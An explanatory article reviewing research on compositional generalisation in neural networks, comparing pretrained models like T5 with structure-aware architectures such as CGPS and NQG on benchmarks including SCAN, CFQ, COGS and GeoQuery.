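# Pretraining versus built-in structure in compositional generalisation

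## What is being compared, and how it is tested

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) gives the example of a person who learns an invented verb, "to dax", and immediately understands "dax twice" and "sing and dax". Neural networks trained from scratch on a small dataset often fail at the equivalent. One remedy is pretraining, which means training a network on a large general body of text before it learns the task under test. A competing remedy is to build linguistic structure into the model, for example by letting it combine meanings only by explicit rules.

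*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) observes that the largest language models cope increasingly well with tasks and languages absent from their training data. Small Transformers (the network design behind most current language models) still make mistakes on new sentence structures when trained only on a small diagnostic dataset. Scale clearly makes some difference, but large and small models differ in so many ways that comparing them can't by itself show what pretraining contributes, or whether built-in structure would work better.

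Researchers test whether a pretrained general-purpose network with no built-in notion of grammar handles new combinations as well as a model with built-in structure, when both are given the same task examples. The two approaches can also be combined, for example by adding a rule-based component to a pretrained network. A clean experiment would therefore need four models, one with both pretraining and built-in structure, one with neither, and one with each alone, all trained on the same examples. The usual measure is exact-match accuracy, the share of outputs identical to the reference answer. It is a harsh measure, because a single wrong symbol in a long output counts as a complete failure.

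### Compositionality and the 1988 challenge

The idea behind all this is the principle of compositionality: the structure of a complex expression, together with the meanings of its parts, fixes what the whole expression means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) describes it as a basic presupposition of most current work on meaning. The logician Richard Montague gave it a precise form, in which every rule of syntax has a partner rule for meanings. If a syntactic rule *F* joins two expressions *a* and *b*, then some operation *G* on meanings satisfies

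$$\text{meaning}(F(a,b)) = G(\text{meaning}(a), \text{meaning}(b))$$

Philosophers dispute whether natural languages obey the principle of compositionality throughout. Opponents point to sentences whose meaning seems to change with the speaker's intentions or the setting, although no single part changes in the same way. The tests described below avoid that problem by using small artificial languages, whose designers generated every sentence and its meaning by rule. These languages are compositional by construction, so the only open question is whether a learner picks up the compositionality.

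Doubts about whether neural networks can generalise compositionally go back to 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* argued against connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple interconnected units. English speakers who know how to say that John loves the girl also know how to say that the girl loves John, whereas someone who had only memorised parts of a phrase book might know one sentence and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity, and explained it by saying that the two sentences consist of the same parts under the same rule. They made the same argument about thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so mental representations must have parts and structure too, which connectionist networks, as they understood them, lacked. They allowed that a network might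 *implement* a structured symbol system, as circuits implement a program. The abstract of *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists, who have no adequate theory of the mind if they cannot explain systematicity, and no alternative theory if they explain it by implementing a language of thought.

This was an argument about what explains human thought, so a high test score would not by itself refute it. A network could get both John sentences right after enough practice on each, but Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing in its design meant that learning to handle one would also enable it to handle the other. Engineers still discuss this part of the objection, now under the name "inductive bias".

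### Inductive bias and where it comes from

Many rules fit any finite set of examples. Suppose the training data contain "walk", "walk twice", "run", "run twice" and plain "jump", each with its correct output. One rule repeats whatever action comes before "twice". Another repeats walking and running but gives an arbitrary output for "jump twice". Both fit all five examples. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the training data equally well.

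A model's architecture can carry such a bias, known as an architectural inductive bias. For example, a decoder (the part of a model that produces the output) that can only build trees will never leave a bracket open. If it also interprets every noun phrase by the same rule, it cannot treat a phrase differently as subject and as object. Models designed around this kind of bias are called structure-aware parsers.

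A network's weights are the numbers it adjusts as it learns. Pretraining leaves them far from random, so they can also bias the network towards some generalisations over others. In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) hypothesise that pretraining helps mainly by placing words with similar uses close together in the network's internal space, so that what the network learns about "walk twice" carries over to "jump twice". If they are right, pretraining should help most where the new combination only swaps one word for another, and less where the sentence has a new structure.

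The last carrier is the training data. GECA finds text fragments that occur in similar contexts and swaps them to create extra examples. These examples eliminate rival rules that the original examples allowed, without changing the learner's preferences. The effect on the test score can be the same as if those preferences had changed, so a fair comparison between pretraining and architecture has to hold the task examples fixed.

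Two pretrained models recur in the experiments. T5, which Google researchers released in 2019, is a sequence-to-sequence model, meaning that it reads one string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes another. It handles every task this way, has no built-in grammar, and comes in sizes from 60 million to 11 billion weights. During pretraining it receives passages with stretches of words removed and learns to fill in the missing words. Fine-tuning then continues training the same weights on the task's own pairs, such as the input "jump twice" and the desired output JUMP JUMP. To isolate the effect of pretraining, Furrer and colleagues also trained the smallest T5 without loading its pretrained weights. They found that pretraining helped on two of the tests below but did not solve either.

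RoBERTa, a model Facebook released in 2019, has only an encoder, which turns each token of a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers). Facebook pretrained it to predict hidden words in ordinary text. It cannot generate an answer by itself, so researchers attach a decoder and fine-tune the two together. The decoder can be a plain one that writes tokens from left to right or one that builds a tree by rule. RoBERTa is therefore useful for comparing pretraining with built-in structure, because researchers can change the architecture while keeping the pretraining the same. Recent large models can also use in-context learning, where the task examples are in the prompt and the weights do not change.

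### SCAN and the missing verb

Lake and Baroni's test, SCAN, pairs commands in simplified English with sequences of actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. A grammar with a 13-word vocabulary generates all 20,910 commands, and the outputs use six actions.

In SCAN's best-known experiment, the training set contains "jump" only as a command on its own, while "walk", "run" and "look" appear in every construction the grammar permits. The test set contains commands such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left and run twice". Lake and Baroni repeated the bare command until it made up about a tenth of all training presentations, so the networks had ample opportunity to learn the word. They tried 180 configurations of recurrent network, a design that reads a sentence one word at a time and that dominated machine translation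 at the time. The best network got 1.2% of the test commands right. When they instead split the commands randomly between training and test, the best network got 99.8% right.

A parallel experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3% accuracy. The outputs explain this result, because the action LTURN occurs throughout the training data, where "walk left" and "look left" also require it, while JUMP occurs only as the answer to "jump". Lake and Baroni found a similar difference when they compared the networks' internal vectors by cosine, a measure of similarity on which 1 means the same direction. The nearest neighbour of "run" was "look", at 0.73, while the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15, so the network did not represent jumping as the same sort of thing as running. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up they wrote with João Loula, reported further experiments that strengthened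 their conclusions.

To test whether a single bare command was too little evidence for any learner, Lake and Baroni added composed "jump" commands to the training set. With eight of them, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. So the networks could learn the pattern, but only gradually, very unlike the way a person applies "twice" to a new verb. In a separate experiment that held out long outputs, the best network trained on sequences of up to 22 actions and got 20.8% right on sequences of 24 to 48.

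Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues soon objected in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. According to Furrer and colleagues' summary of this analysis, the actions in a SCAN output depend very little on one another, so simpler models tend to do better. A high score may reflect a good fit with this one toy language.

### CFQ and how to measure novelty

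Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, wanted something larger and closer to real use. Their Compositional Freebase Questions, CFQ for short, contains 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. The task is to translate each question into SPARQL, a language for querying databases, so that the query would retrieve the answer from Freebase, a public database of facts. With placeholders for the names, a simple case is "Did M0 executive produce M1", whose translation is

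`SELECT count(*) WHERE {M0 ns:film.producer.films_executive_produced M1}`

Generating the questions took 443 rules, against 38 for SCAN.

The more influential contribution was a method for splitting examples between training and test sets. If the training set has "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", a good test set has "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which arrange only familiar parts in new ways. Keysers and colleagues quantified this idea. The generator records which rules produced each example. The individual rules are the *atoms*, and the *compounds* are combinations of rules within that record. The calculation gives less weight to a compound that nearly always occurs inside one particular larger compound, to avoid double counting.

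For two frequency distributions *P* and *Q*, where *p* and *q* are the shares of item *k* in each, the Chernoff coefficient measures their overlap:

$$C_\alpha(P \| Q) = \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

It equals 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Write *V* for the training set, *W* for the test set, and *F* with a subscript *A* or *C* for the frequencies of atoms or compounds. The two divergences are then

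$$D_A(V \| W) = 1 - C_{0.5}(F_A(V) \| F_A(W))$$

$$D_C(V \| W) = 1 - C_{0.1}(F_C(V) \| F_C(W))$$

With a low α, the divergence depends mainly on whether a compound occurs in training at all, and much less on how often. If a dataset has just two compounds, in proportions of 90 to 10 in training and 10 to 90 in the test set, the divergence is 0.40 with α at 0.5 but only 0.15 with α at 0.1. If the training set instead contains only one of the compounds and the test set contains both equally, the divergence is 0.29 with α at 0.5 but 0.46 with α at 0.1. For atoms, where the aim is to match the two sets as closely as possible, Keysers and colleagues preferred the symmetrical setting of 0.5.

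A *maximum compound divergence* (MCD) split makes compound divergence as high as possible while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. An algorithm builds the training and test sets one example at a time, each time choosing the example that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. It sometimes removes an example to avoid getting stuck. The MCD splits that Keysers and colleagues made for CFQ and SCAN have compound divergences of about 0.7, compared with zero for a random split of CFQ.

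Three general-purpose architectures were trained from scratch on both kinds of split. They were the LSTM, which is a recurrent network, the Transformer, and the Universal Transformer, a Transformer variant that applies the same layer repeatedly.

| Mean accuracy (%) | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 99.9 | 6.1 | 97.4 | 14.9 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 1.1 | 98.5 | 17.9 |
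| Universal Transformer | 99.9 | 1.2 | 98.0 | 18.9 |

These results are historical baselines from models with no pretraining. Accuracy collapsed on CFQ despite about 96,000 training examples. Across splits of intermediate difficulty, accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose (R² between 0.81 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.22 for differences in length). The most common mistake was leaving out a clause. For example, given "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", the best system dropped the condition "female".

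The weakness of MCD splits is that it's hard to say exactly what is new about the test questions. Keysers and colleagues printed twenty random questions from each of the training and test sets of one split and remarked that a reader cannot easily tell the two lists apart. A low score shows that a model has trouble with unfamiliar combinations but gives little indication of which linguistic skill it lacks.

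### COGS: new places for words, new places for phrases

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, made that same criticism of CFQ and took the opposite route. They chose 21 specific kinds of novelty that English speakers handle, and made sure that the training set contained no instance of any. The task is semantic parsing, which means translating a sentence into a logical form, a formal representation of its meaning. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

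`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2,x1) AND eat.theme(x2,x4)`

The numbers are the positions of the words in the sentence, counted from zero. The asterisk marks "the" rather than "a". The agent is the one who eats, and the theme is what gets eaten.

In the training set, "hedgehog" occurs in only one example, as a subject. The test includes sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object. The training set has thousands of subjects and objects, so the sentence pattern is familiar and only the use of "hedgehog" as an object is new. Handling a known word in a known structure where that word never occurred in the task's training set is called *lexical generalisation*. For a pretrained model, however, the pretraining data already contained "hedgehog" many times, in every grammatical position.

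COGS also tests phrases in new positions. In the training set, phrases like "on the plate" attach only to nouns in the object, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". In the test set, they attach to nouns in the subject, as in "The cake on the table burned". Swapping individual words in a training sentence cannot produce this test sentence, because no training sentence has the same structure. Handling a phrase structure, position or nesting depth that is absent from training is called *structural generalisation*. The other two structural types in COGS test depth. Training sentences nest phrases up to two levels deep ("Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced"), and test sentences nest them three to twelve levels deep. One type nests clauses, and the other nests phrases such as "the ball in the bottle on the table".

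The other 18 types are lexical, and this lopsidedness has consequences for every overall score on COGS. The test set has 1,000 examples of each type. A model that is perfect on all the lexical types and gets every structural example wrong scores

$$\frac{18 \times 1000}{21 \times 1000} = \frac{18}{21} \approx 85.7\%$$

A model can reach an accuracy in the mid-eighties on COGS without any structural generalisation. Each structural type contributes less than five percentage points to the total, so anyone comparing two models needs the results by type.

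Kim and Linzen's own models, again without pretraining, fell far below that ceiling. All of them scored between 96% and 99% on new sentences of the familiar kinds, but on the 21 new kinds a small Transformer averaged 35%, and two versions of the LSTM averaged 32% and 16%. Runs that differed only in their random starting point varied widely. Nearly all of the successes were lexical. The Transformer's 35% works out at about 41% on the lexical types and zero on each structural one, and the best structural result of any model was 2%. The Transformer's scores also varied widely within the lexical types. It was almost perfect at turning a verb known only in the active into a passive, but got 31% on the test with the hedgehog. About an eighth of its errors were malformed outputs, often missing a closing bracket, which a tree-building decoder cannot leave out.

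Kim and Linzen then raised the number of training examples for each critical word from one to 100. The Transformer's average score rose to 63%, but only because it improved on the lexical types. Its scores on the structural types did not change, as expected, since more sentences containing "hedgehog" don't show where "on the plate" can appear. A Transformer with five times as many weights did no better than the original. Kim and Linzen concluded that higher scores would probably require a stronger structural bias than Transformers and LSTMs have, and suggested tree-structured models as one option.

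Researchers disagree about whether the structural types are a reasonable test. Variable names are word positions, so the longer sentences in the depth types need names that never appear in any training output. Moisio and colleagues consider both depth types practically impossible for a sequence-to-sequence model for this reason. Kim and Linzen had anticipated this objection and found that only 0.5% of the depth errors had the right structure but the wrong numbering, while in 90.3% the model stopped too early. This is some evidence of a problem beyond the numbering, but a model that cannot produce the next variable name might also stop early, so the finding doesn't fully answer the objection.

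The type with "the cake on the plate" avoids this problem, but there is an objection to it in principle. Geiger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a test of this sort is fair only if the training data show each rule applied to every kind of argument it takes in the test. COGS does not meet that standard, because its training set never shows the rule for forming sentences applied to a subject of this form. Moisio and colleagues reply that the standard is too strict, since people readily understand complex subjects of a form they have never come across and it is reasonable to expect the same of a model. The comparison with people is uncertain, however, because people do encounter some subjects of this form as children. In a sample of speech addressed to children, Kim and Linzen counted 13 statements in which a phrase like "on the plate" modified the subject, and more than 100 in which it modified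 the object. They acknowledge that nobody had tested whether people could manage with no examples. A pretrained model is somewhere between these two cases, since it has read countless English sentences with subjects like "the cake on the table", but none paired with a COGS logical form.

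## T5 against specialised architectures on SCAN and CFQ

Furrer and colleagues made the first direct comparison of pretraining and specialised architectures in 2020. They fine-tuned five sizes of T5 and compared the results with published scores for models that other researchers had designed for SCAN. They also retrained one of those models, CGPS, on the MCD splits of SCAN and CFQ, on which its designers had not tested it. Pretrained T5 roughly matched the specialised models on SCAN's "jump" test and clearly beat CGPS on CFQ. But even the largest T5 got most of the CFQ test questions wrong, and pretraining lowered T5's accuracy on long SCAN commands.

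### How CGPS separates actions from their order

Li, Zhao and colleagues introduced CGPS in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019), where they began by diagnosing why ordinary networks fail on "jump". In the training set, no command of more than one word produces the action JUMP. A network can learn this as a rule, which fits all the training data but fails on every test command. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019), which introduced a very similar model called Syntactic Attention, also notes that the correlation exists in the training data and that a learner has to ignore it to pass the test.

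The remedy in CGPS is to give each word two vectors. The primitive vector, *p*, records which action the word stands for, and the function vector, *f*, records how the word affects the order of actions. A recurrent network reads only the function vectors. At each output step *j* it assigns a weight *a* to every input word *i*, with the weights adding up to 1 (a mechanism known as attention). The model then averages the primitive vectors using these weights, and chooses the next action from that average alone:

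$$v_j = \sum_i a_{j,i}\, p_i \qquad\quad \hat{y}_j = \text{softmax}(W v_j + b)$$

Here *W* and *b* are learned weights, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for each possible action.

The command "jump twice after look" should become LOOK JUMP JUMP, so the network has to attend to the fourth word, then to the first word twice. "Walk twice after look" requires the same sequence of positions, and the training set contains many commands like it. The network then only has to look up JUMP instead of WALK, which it can learn from the bare command "jump".

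Separate vectors do not guarantee this result, because the function vector for "jump" could still differ from the one for "walk" and send the attention to the wrong places. Li and colleagues therefore penalised large vectors and added random noise to them during training. Both measures push the network to drop distinctions it doesn't need, and nothing in the training data requires it to order jumping differently from walking. They also kept the decoder from receiving the action it had just written, since information about actions could then reach the part that handles order.

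The full model scored 98.8% on the "jump" test. With only one vector per word, accuracy fell to 63.4% and varied widely between runs. With two vectors but no penalty or noise, it fell to 14.1%, about the same as the best earlier model in the comparison. So most of the benefit depends on combining the two vectors with pressure to discard information.

CGPS has a built-in assumption that each output symbol comes from some input word, and that the order of the symbols doesn't depend on which actions they are. SCAN's designers made both true by construction. The idea also carries over to some other small tasks. In an English-to-French test with the invented adjective "daxy", CGPS raised accuracy from 12.5% to 62.5%, although the test had only eight sentence pairs. Li and colleagues considered long commands a different problem and made no claim about them. CGPS scored 20.3% on SCAN's length split,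 which comes from Lake and Baroni's experiment with long outputs.

Other SCAN-inspired models reach higher scores, often with extra help. Furrer and colleagues describe one that needs pairs of related inputs and outputs, and two that train on a family of grammars resembling SCAN's. LANE needs no such resources. One of its modules picks out a short expression in the command, another translates the expression and stores the result in memory, and the two learn together on progressively harder examples. It scores 100% on the SCAN splits its designers reported, including length and MCD. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) presents MIRAGE, which scores 99.6% on SCAN after training on randomly generated grammars. However, MIRAGE receives a specification of the SCAN grammar at test time, so unlike T5, it doesn't have to learn the rules from examples.

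### What pretraining added on SCAN

Furrer and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on SCAN for about 20,000 steps because the usual 256,000 led to overfitting on such a small dataset. They chose the number of steps using the random split. They averaged five runs for most results but ran the three largest models only once on the traditional SCAN splits. The table gives exact-match accuracy. "Around right" is a split from *Rearranging the Familiar* in which the training set contains "walk around left" and "walk opposite right" but no command with "around right".

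| Accuracy (%) | Add jump | Turn left | Around right | Length | SCAN, MCD | CFQ, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small, no pretraining | 1.4 | 45.7 | 5.3 | 19.4 | 0.9 | 21.4 |
| T5-small | 84.1 | 73.0 | 31.8 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 28.0 |
| T5-base | 99.5 | 62.0 | 33.2 | 14.4 | 15.4 | 31.2 |
| T5-11B | 98.3 | 87.9 | 49.2 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 40.9 |
| CGPS | 98.8 | 99.7 | 83.2 | 20.3 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| LANE | 100 | not reported | 100 | 100 | 100 | not reported |

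The clearest evidence for pretraining comes from two T5-small models tested on "add jump". They differ only in pretraining, and the pretrained model scored 84.1% while the other scored 1.4%. T5-base reached 99.5%, but this further gain is less informative because T5-base has more than three times as many weights as T5-small, and Furrer and colleagues did not train an unpretrained version of it. The other larger models in the table also have no unpretrained version, so their scores mix the effects of pretraining and size.

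Comparing T5 only with its own unpretrained version can also make pretraining look better than it is. A standard Transformer trained from scratch scored 99.6% on "turn left" and 53.3% on "around right", and no pretrained T5 matched either figure. Unpretrained T5-small, also a Transformer, scored far lower on both splits, for reasons that Furrer and colleagues could not explain. On these two splits, some of T5's gain from pretraining therefore only made up for a shortfall that the standard Transformer didn't have. This doesn't affect the "add jump" result, since the standard Transformer scored only 1.0% on that split.

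On the length split, pretraining lowered T5-small from 19.4% to 10.9%, and T5-11B scored 2.0%. Furrer and colleagues left open whether models learn habits in pretraining that interfere with producing long outputs. Caution is warranted because design differences unrelated to pretraining can change the score by more than pretraining did. Without any pretraining, the standard Transformer scored 0.0% on this split, while a variant called the Evolved Transformer scored 19.8%.

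*The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) adds to the doubts about unpretrained baselines. Researchers had usually taken their settings from machine translation, and the paper reports large gains on tests like these from changes as simple as training for longer and rescaling the word vectors. It also reports that encoding the distance between words, instead of their absolute positions, helps a Transformer decide when to end a long output. A poorly tuned baseline would exaggerate the benefit of pretraining. That could hardly account for a rise from 1.4% to 84.1%, but it could matter for the much smaller differences on CFQ.

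### Why the SCAN models did badly on CFQ

On CFQ, with model size held constant, pretraining raised the small model's accuracy from 21.4% to 28.0%. T5-11B reached 40.9%, but this further increase, about two thirds of the total gain over the unpretrained small model, has no control for size. Furrer and colleagues also sorted the results of one CFQ split by length and found that pretraining helped only up to the length of the longest training sentences. Beyond that, accuracy was zero with or without pretraining.

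CGPS did worse than any general-purpose model in the comparison. It scored 7.1%, about half the 14.9% of the LSTM with attention, which has no special mechanism for compositional generalisation. Furrer and colleagues expected CGPS to gain little, since few questions in an MCD split differ from the training questions by a single swapped word. That doesn't explain why it scored below the general-purpose models, or why it was already well behind them on splits with only moderate compound divergence. They concluded that the CGPS mechanism performs poorly under any shift in how parts combine.

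*Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (2021) reports that a Transformer-based version of CGPS scored between 3% and 8% on SCAN's three MCD splits. When a test command contained the unfamiliar combination "jump around left twice", the model treated it as the familiar "jump around left thrice". It had learned which phrases resemble each other but not what "twice" does to the phrase before it. With extra prediction tasks during training, the same kind of model reached 100% on at least two of the MCD splits and on the length split, measured on held-out development data, so the failure was not inevitable for this architecture.

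CGPS may be failing on CFQ partly because the task doesn't suit its input and output format. The model can only write a symbol by attending to an input word, but a database query contains symbols such as SELECT that correspond to no word in the question. To work around this, Furrer and colleagues put dummy tokens in front of every question, one for each such symbol. They also tuned the model's settings on a random split of CFQ.

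The result is therefore evidence against CGPS and against the hope that success on SCAN would carry over to CFQ, but it is much weaker evidence about built-in structure in general. The only other specialised model that Furrer and colleagues ran on CFQ was the Neural Shuffle-Exchange Network, designed for learning algorithms, which scored 2.8%. That network scored at most 56.6% even on a random split, so its difficulty was not specific to new combinations. They did not test LANE, which they expected to need substantial changes. A decoder that Guo and colleagues designed for CFQ in 2020 reached 69.0%, far above T5-11B, so built-in structure can work on CFQ when it is designed for that benchmark.

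The comparison also doesn't include a pretrained version of CGPS, so one of the four models needed for a clean experiment is missing. Later work with RoBERTa comes closer to such an experiment.

### Do similar words explain the gain?

If pretraining helps by placing similar words close together, as Furrer and colleagues suggest, it should help most where the test swaps a single word. This was true for T5-small, where pretraining added 83 points on "add jump", compared with about 27 points on "turn left" and on "around right". The results do not all fit this pattern, however. T5-base scored 99.2% on a split that holds out "opposite right" with every verb, although this split also requires more than swapping one verb for another.

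They did not measure the distances between words in T5, so the explanation remained a hypothesis. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, found indirect evidence using Transformers and LSTMs with no pretraining on ordinary text. They added new verbs such as "swim" and "clap" to SCAN's training set, each behaving exactly like "walk", and removed other examples to keep the set from growing. "Jump" still appeared only as a bare command. As the number of verbs rose, accuracy on the original "jump" test became nearly perfect, and the vector for "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs.

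This fits the idea that closeness helps, although the two changes could share a cause. It also shows that a network can reach this result without general text. But Patel and colleagues achieved it by changing the task examples, so their result cannot replace a comparison in which the examples stay fixed.

In another experiment, closer to pretraining, they first trained a Transformer on an artificial language with 50 SCAN-like verbs and then fine-tuned it on the original SCAN data. The model generalised very poorly when fine-tuning could change all the weights, but nearly perfectly when they froze everything except the word vectors and the output layer. They interpret this to mean that the frozen model already has the rules and only has to place the new verb among the ones it knows. T5 managed "add jump" without any freezing, and one plausible reason is that its pretraining text had already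 used "jump" in the same ways as "walk" and "run".

If this account is right, pretraining and CGPS use different methods to solve the same part of the problem, which is making "jump" interchangeable with other verbs. Neither provides a rule for building phrases longer or more deeply combined than those in the training set, and both do badly on the length and MCD splits.

### Human-written questions

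SCAN and CFQ were both generated from grammars, which may favour models designed to infer one. People phrase the same request in many ways. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (Shaw, Chang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether models would rank the same way on questions that people had written. Its main test was GeoQuery, a set of several hundred questions about US geography, such as "which state has the highest peak in the country", each paired with a formal query.

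Shaw and colleagues divided GeoQuery in four ways. The standard split has few unfamiliar patterns in its test set. The template split puts new query patterns in the test set, and the length split puts the longer questions there. The fourth split, which they called target maximum compound divergence (TMCD), adapts the MCD method to data with no known generating grammar by counting combinations only in the formal queries. For example, the query symbols `longest` and `river` are atoms, and `longest(river)` is a compound.

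NQG-T5 has two separately trained parts. NQG learns a grammar from the training examples and uses it to translate the question. If the grammar produces no translation, the system returns T5's instead.

Each rule in the grammar pairs a piece of English with a piece of the output. In SCAN, one rule pairs "*x* thrice" with "*x x x*", where *x* can be any phrase the grammar covers. This is the same arrangement as Montague's, with a meaning rule for every syntactic rule, except that NQG has to find the rules for itself. It starts with one rule for each training example, which amounts to memorising them all. Then it looks for ways to split rules into reusable pieces. The pair "largest state" and `largest(state)` can become a rule for "largest *x*" and another for "state". NQG accepts a change only if it lowers the following total, while keeping the ability to derive every training example:

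$$L = l_N C_N + l_T C_T - \sum_{(x,y)} \log_2 \frac{|Z_{x,y}|}{|Z_{x,*}|}$$

*C* with subscript *N* is the number of placeholders in all the rules, *C* with subscript *T* is the number of ordinary symbols, and the two *l* terms set the weight of each. The numerator of the fraction is the number of ways the grammar can derive the correct output *y* from the input *x*, and the denominator is the number of ways it can derive any output from *x*. The formula therefore favours a small grammar that seldom allows a wrong translation. NQG reduced 16,727 examples to 21 rules on SCAN, but needed 234 rules for 600 examples on GeoQuery. When the grammar allows several translations of a question, a neural network chooses between them.

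| Accuracy (%) | SCAN, length | GeoQuery, standard | GeoQuery, template | GeoQuery, length | GeoQuery, TMCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGPS | 20.3 | 62.1 | 32.8 | 9.3 | 32.3 |
| T5-base alone | 14.4 | 92.9 | 87.0 | 39.1 | 54.3 |
| NQG alone | 100 | 76.8 | 61.9 | 37.4 | 41.1 |
| NQG-T5-base | 100 | 92.9 | 88.8 | 52.2 | 56.6 |

NQG alone also scored 100% on the other SCAN splits in the study, including MCD. On GeoQuery it trailed T5 on every split, mainly because it often produced no answer. On the TMCD split, its grammar covered 43.7% of the questions, and it got 94.1% of those right. This kind of grammar fails on unfamiliar phrasing because the question must contain the exact words of its rules. CGPS beat T5 on SCAN's length split but did much worse than T5 on GeoQuery's length split, so it is risky to choose a model by its SCAN score.

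T5 had the opposite weakness. It always produced an answer, but often followed familiar patterns too closely. For "how many states are next to major rivers", the correct query contains `major` followed by `river`, a sequence that never occurs in the training outputs. T5 produced `major` followed by `intersection`, which occurs 28 times. In about a quarter of its errors on the TMCD split, the first wrong symbol appeared where the correct one would have completed a three-symbol sequence absent from training. On the length split, its outputs were rarely much longer than the longest training outputs.

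NQG-T5 equalled or beat both NQG and T5 on every GeoQuery split, gaining 13 points on the length split but only 2 on TMCD. It uses T5's answers wherever NQG's grammar has none, so subtracting NQG's published score from the combined score gives the share of all questions that T5 got right where the grammar had no answer. On the TMCD split, T5 must therefore have been right on about 89% of the questions that the grammar covered, against NQG's 94%, which left little to gain. On the length split, the figures were about 56% and 86%. The grammar was most useful for long questions made of familiar phrases. T5 did poorly on the questions that the grammar could not cover, getting only a little over a quarter of them right on either split.

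On Spider, a set of human-written questions with answers in the database language SQL, the grammar contributed almost nothing. NQG alone scored between 0% and 1.3%, because a phrase in an English question often corresponds to several separate places in an SQL query. T5-3B, which has 3 billion weights, scored 69.6% on the TMCD split, and 69.5% with NQG added.

These results suggest that neither pretraining nor built-in structure is sufficient on its own. A 21-rule grammar solves SCAN completely, while a T5 with 11 billion weights fails on long commands. However, the grammar covers less than half of the harder GeoQuery questions and almost none of Spider.

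The study is less useful for measuring how much pretraining and built-in structure each contribute. Shaw and colleagues did not run T5 without its pretrained weights, so its lead over CGPS on GeoQuery may come partly from its architecture as well as its pretraining. NQG also uses a pretrained model, BERT, to choose between its translations. Even "NQG alone" therefore combines the two approaches, although its coverage depends only on the grammar.

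### Changing the output format

There is another place to put linguistic structure, which is the output the model has to write. The CFQ question "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?" mentions directing once, but its SPARQL query needs four clauses, one for each pairing of a director with a film. Furrer and colleagues rewrote such queries in a compact form closer to the English:

`{M0, M1} directed {M2, M3}`

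A model can learn to write an intermediate representation, which a simple program then expands into the full query. With this format, T5-11B scored 42.1% on CFQ, up from 40.9%. This was the best overall score in the study, but the margin of error was about nine points, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

*Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Pre-trained Models Using Intermediate Representations* (Herzig, Shaw and colleagues, 2021) improved accuracy far more with the same idea. Its format for CFQ grouped clauses that share a subject and a relation, shortened relation names and bracketed each clause. This raised T5-base from 34.6% to 60.8%. The 34.6% baseline is higher than in Furrer and colleagues' table partly because Herzig and colleagues sorted the clauses and deleted duplicates before scoring. Most of the gain came from the grouping, without which accuracy on the development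 data was only 38.7%.

They then added a correction step. A first model writes a query, a program replaces the names and variables in it with a placeholder, and a second model reads the question together with this outline and writes the final query. With both techniques, T5-base reached 67.8%. T5-3B reached 83.8%, well above the 69.0% of the decoder that Guo and colleagues had built for CFQ.

Their most useful experiment for the present question used T5-small, with and without pretraining and with and without the new format.

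| T5-small on CFQ, MCD (%) | Ordinary queries | Intermediate representation |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 20.8 | 22.6 |
| Pretraining | 28.0 | 47.9 |

Pretraining alone added 7.2 points and the format alone added 1.8. The combination scored 47.9%, compared with the roughly 30% expected if the two effects were independent. Herzig and colleagues concluded that the format lets the model use information from pretraining that it couldn't use before because of the mismatch between English and SPARQL. On SQL questions, their format lowered the unpretrained model's score from 33.7% to 21.9% but raised the pretrained model's score from 41.8% to 46.5%.

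That interaction may be specific to their formats. Furrer and colleagues found that their simpler format noticeably helped a Transformer with no pretraining, at every level of compound divergence they tried. Still, the four-way comparison shows that testing each ingredient separately can mislead, because a researcher who tried its format only on unpretrained models would have discarded it.

Whether the result counts for pretraining or for built-in structure depends partly on how the two are defined. The network is an unmodified T5, but people had to design the format by studying T5's errors, and they must repeat this work for each new output language. Rewriting the queries in this format also makes the test somewhat easier, because it lowers the share of development-set structures that are absent from training from 91.7% to 80.9%.

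T5 gets more direct help on SCAN. Herzig and colleagues added brackets to the action sequences to mark which actions belong together. They placed the brackets using a grammar that parses the command. T5-base's score rose from about 15% to 100% on two of the three MCD splits and from 14.5% to 54.7% on the length split. The training outputs in effect contained the phrase structure of every command, so these scores are not evidence that T5 would have discovered that structure itself.

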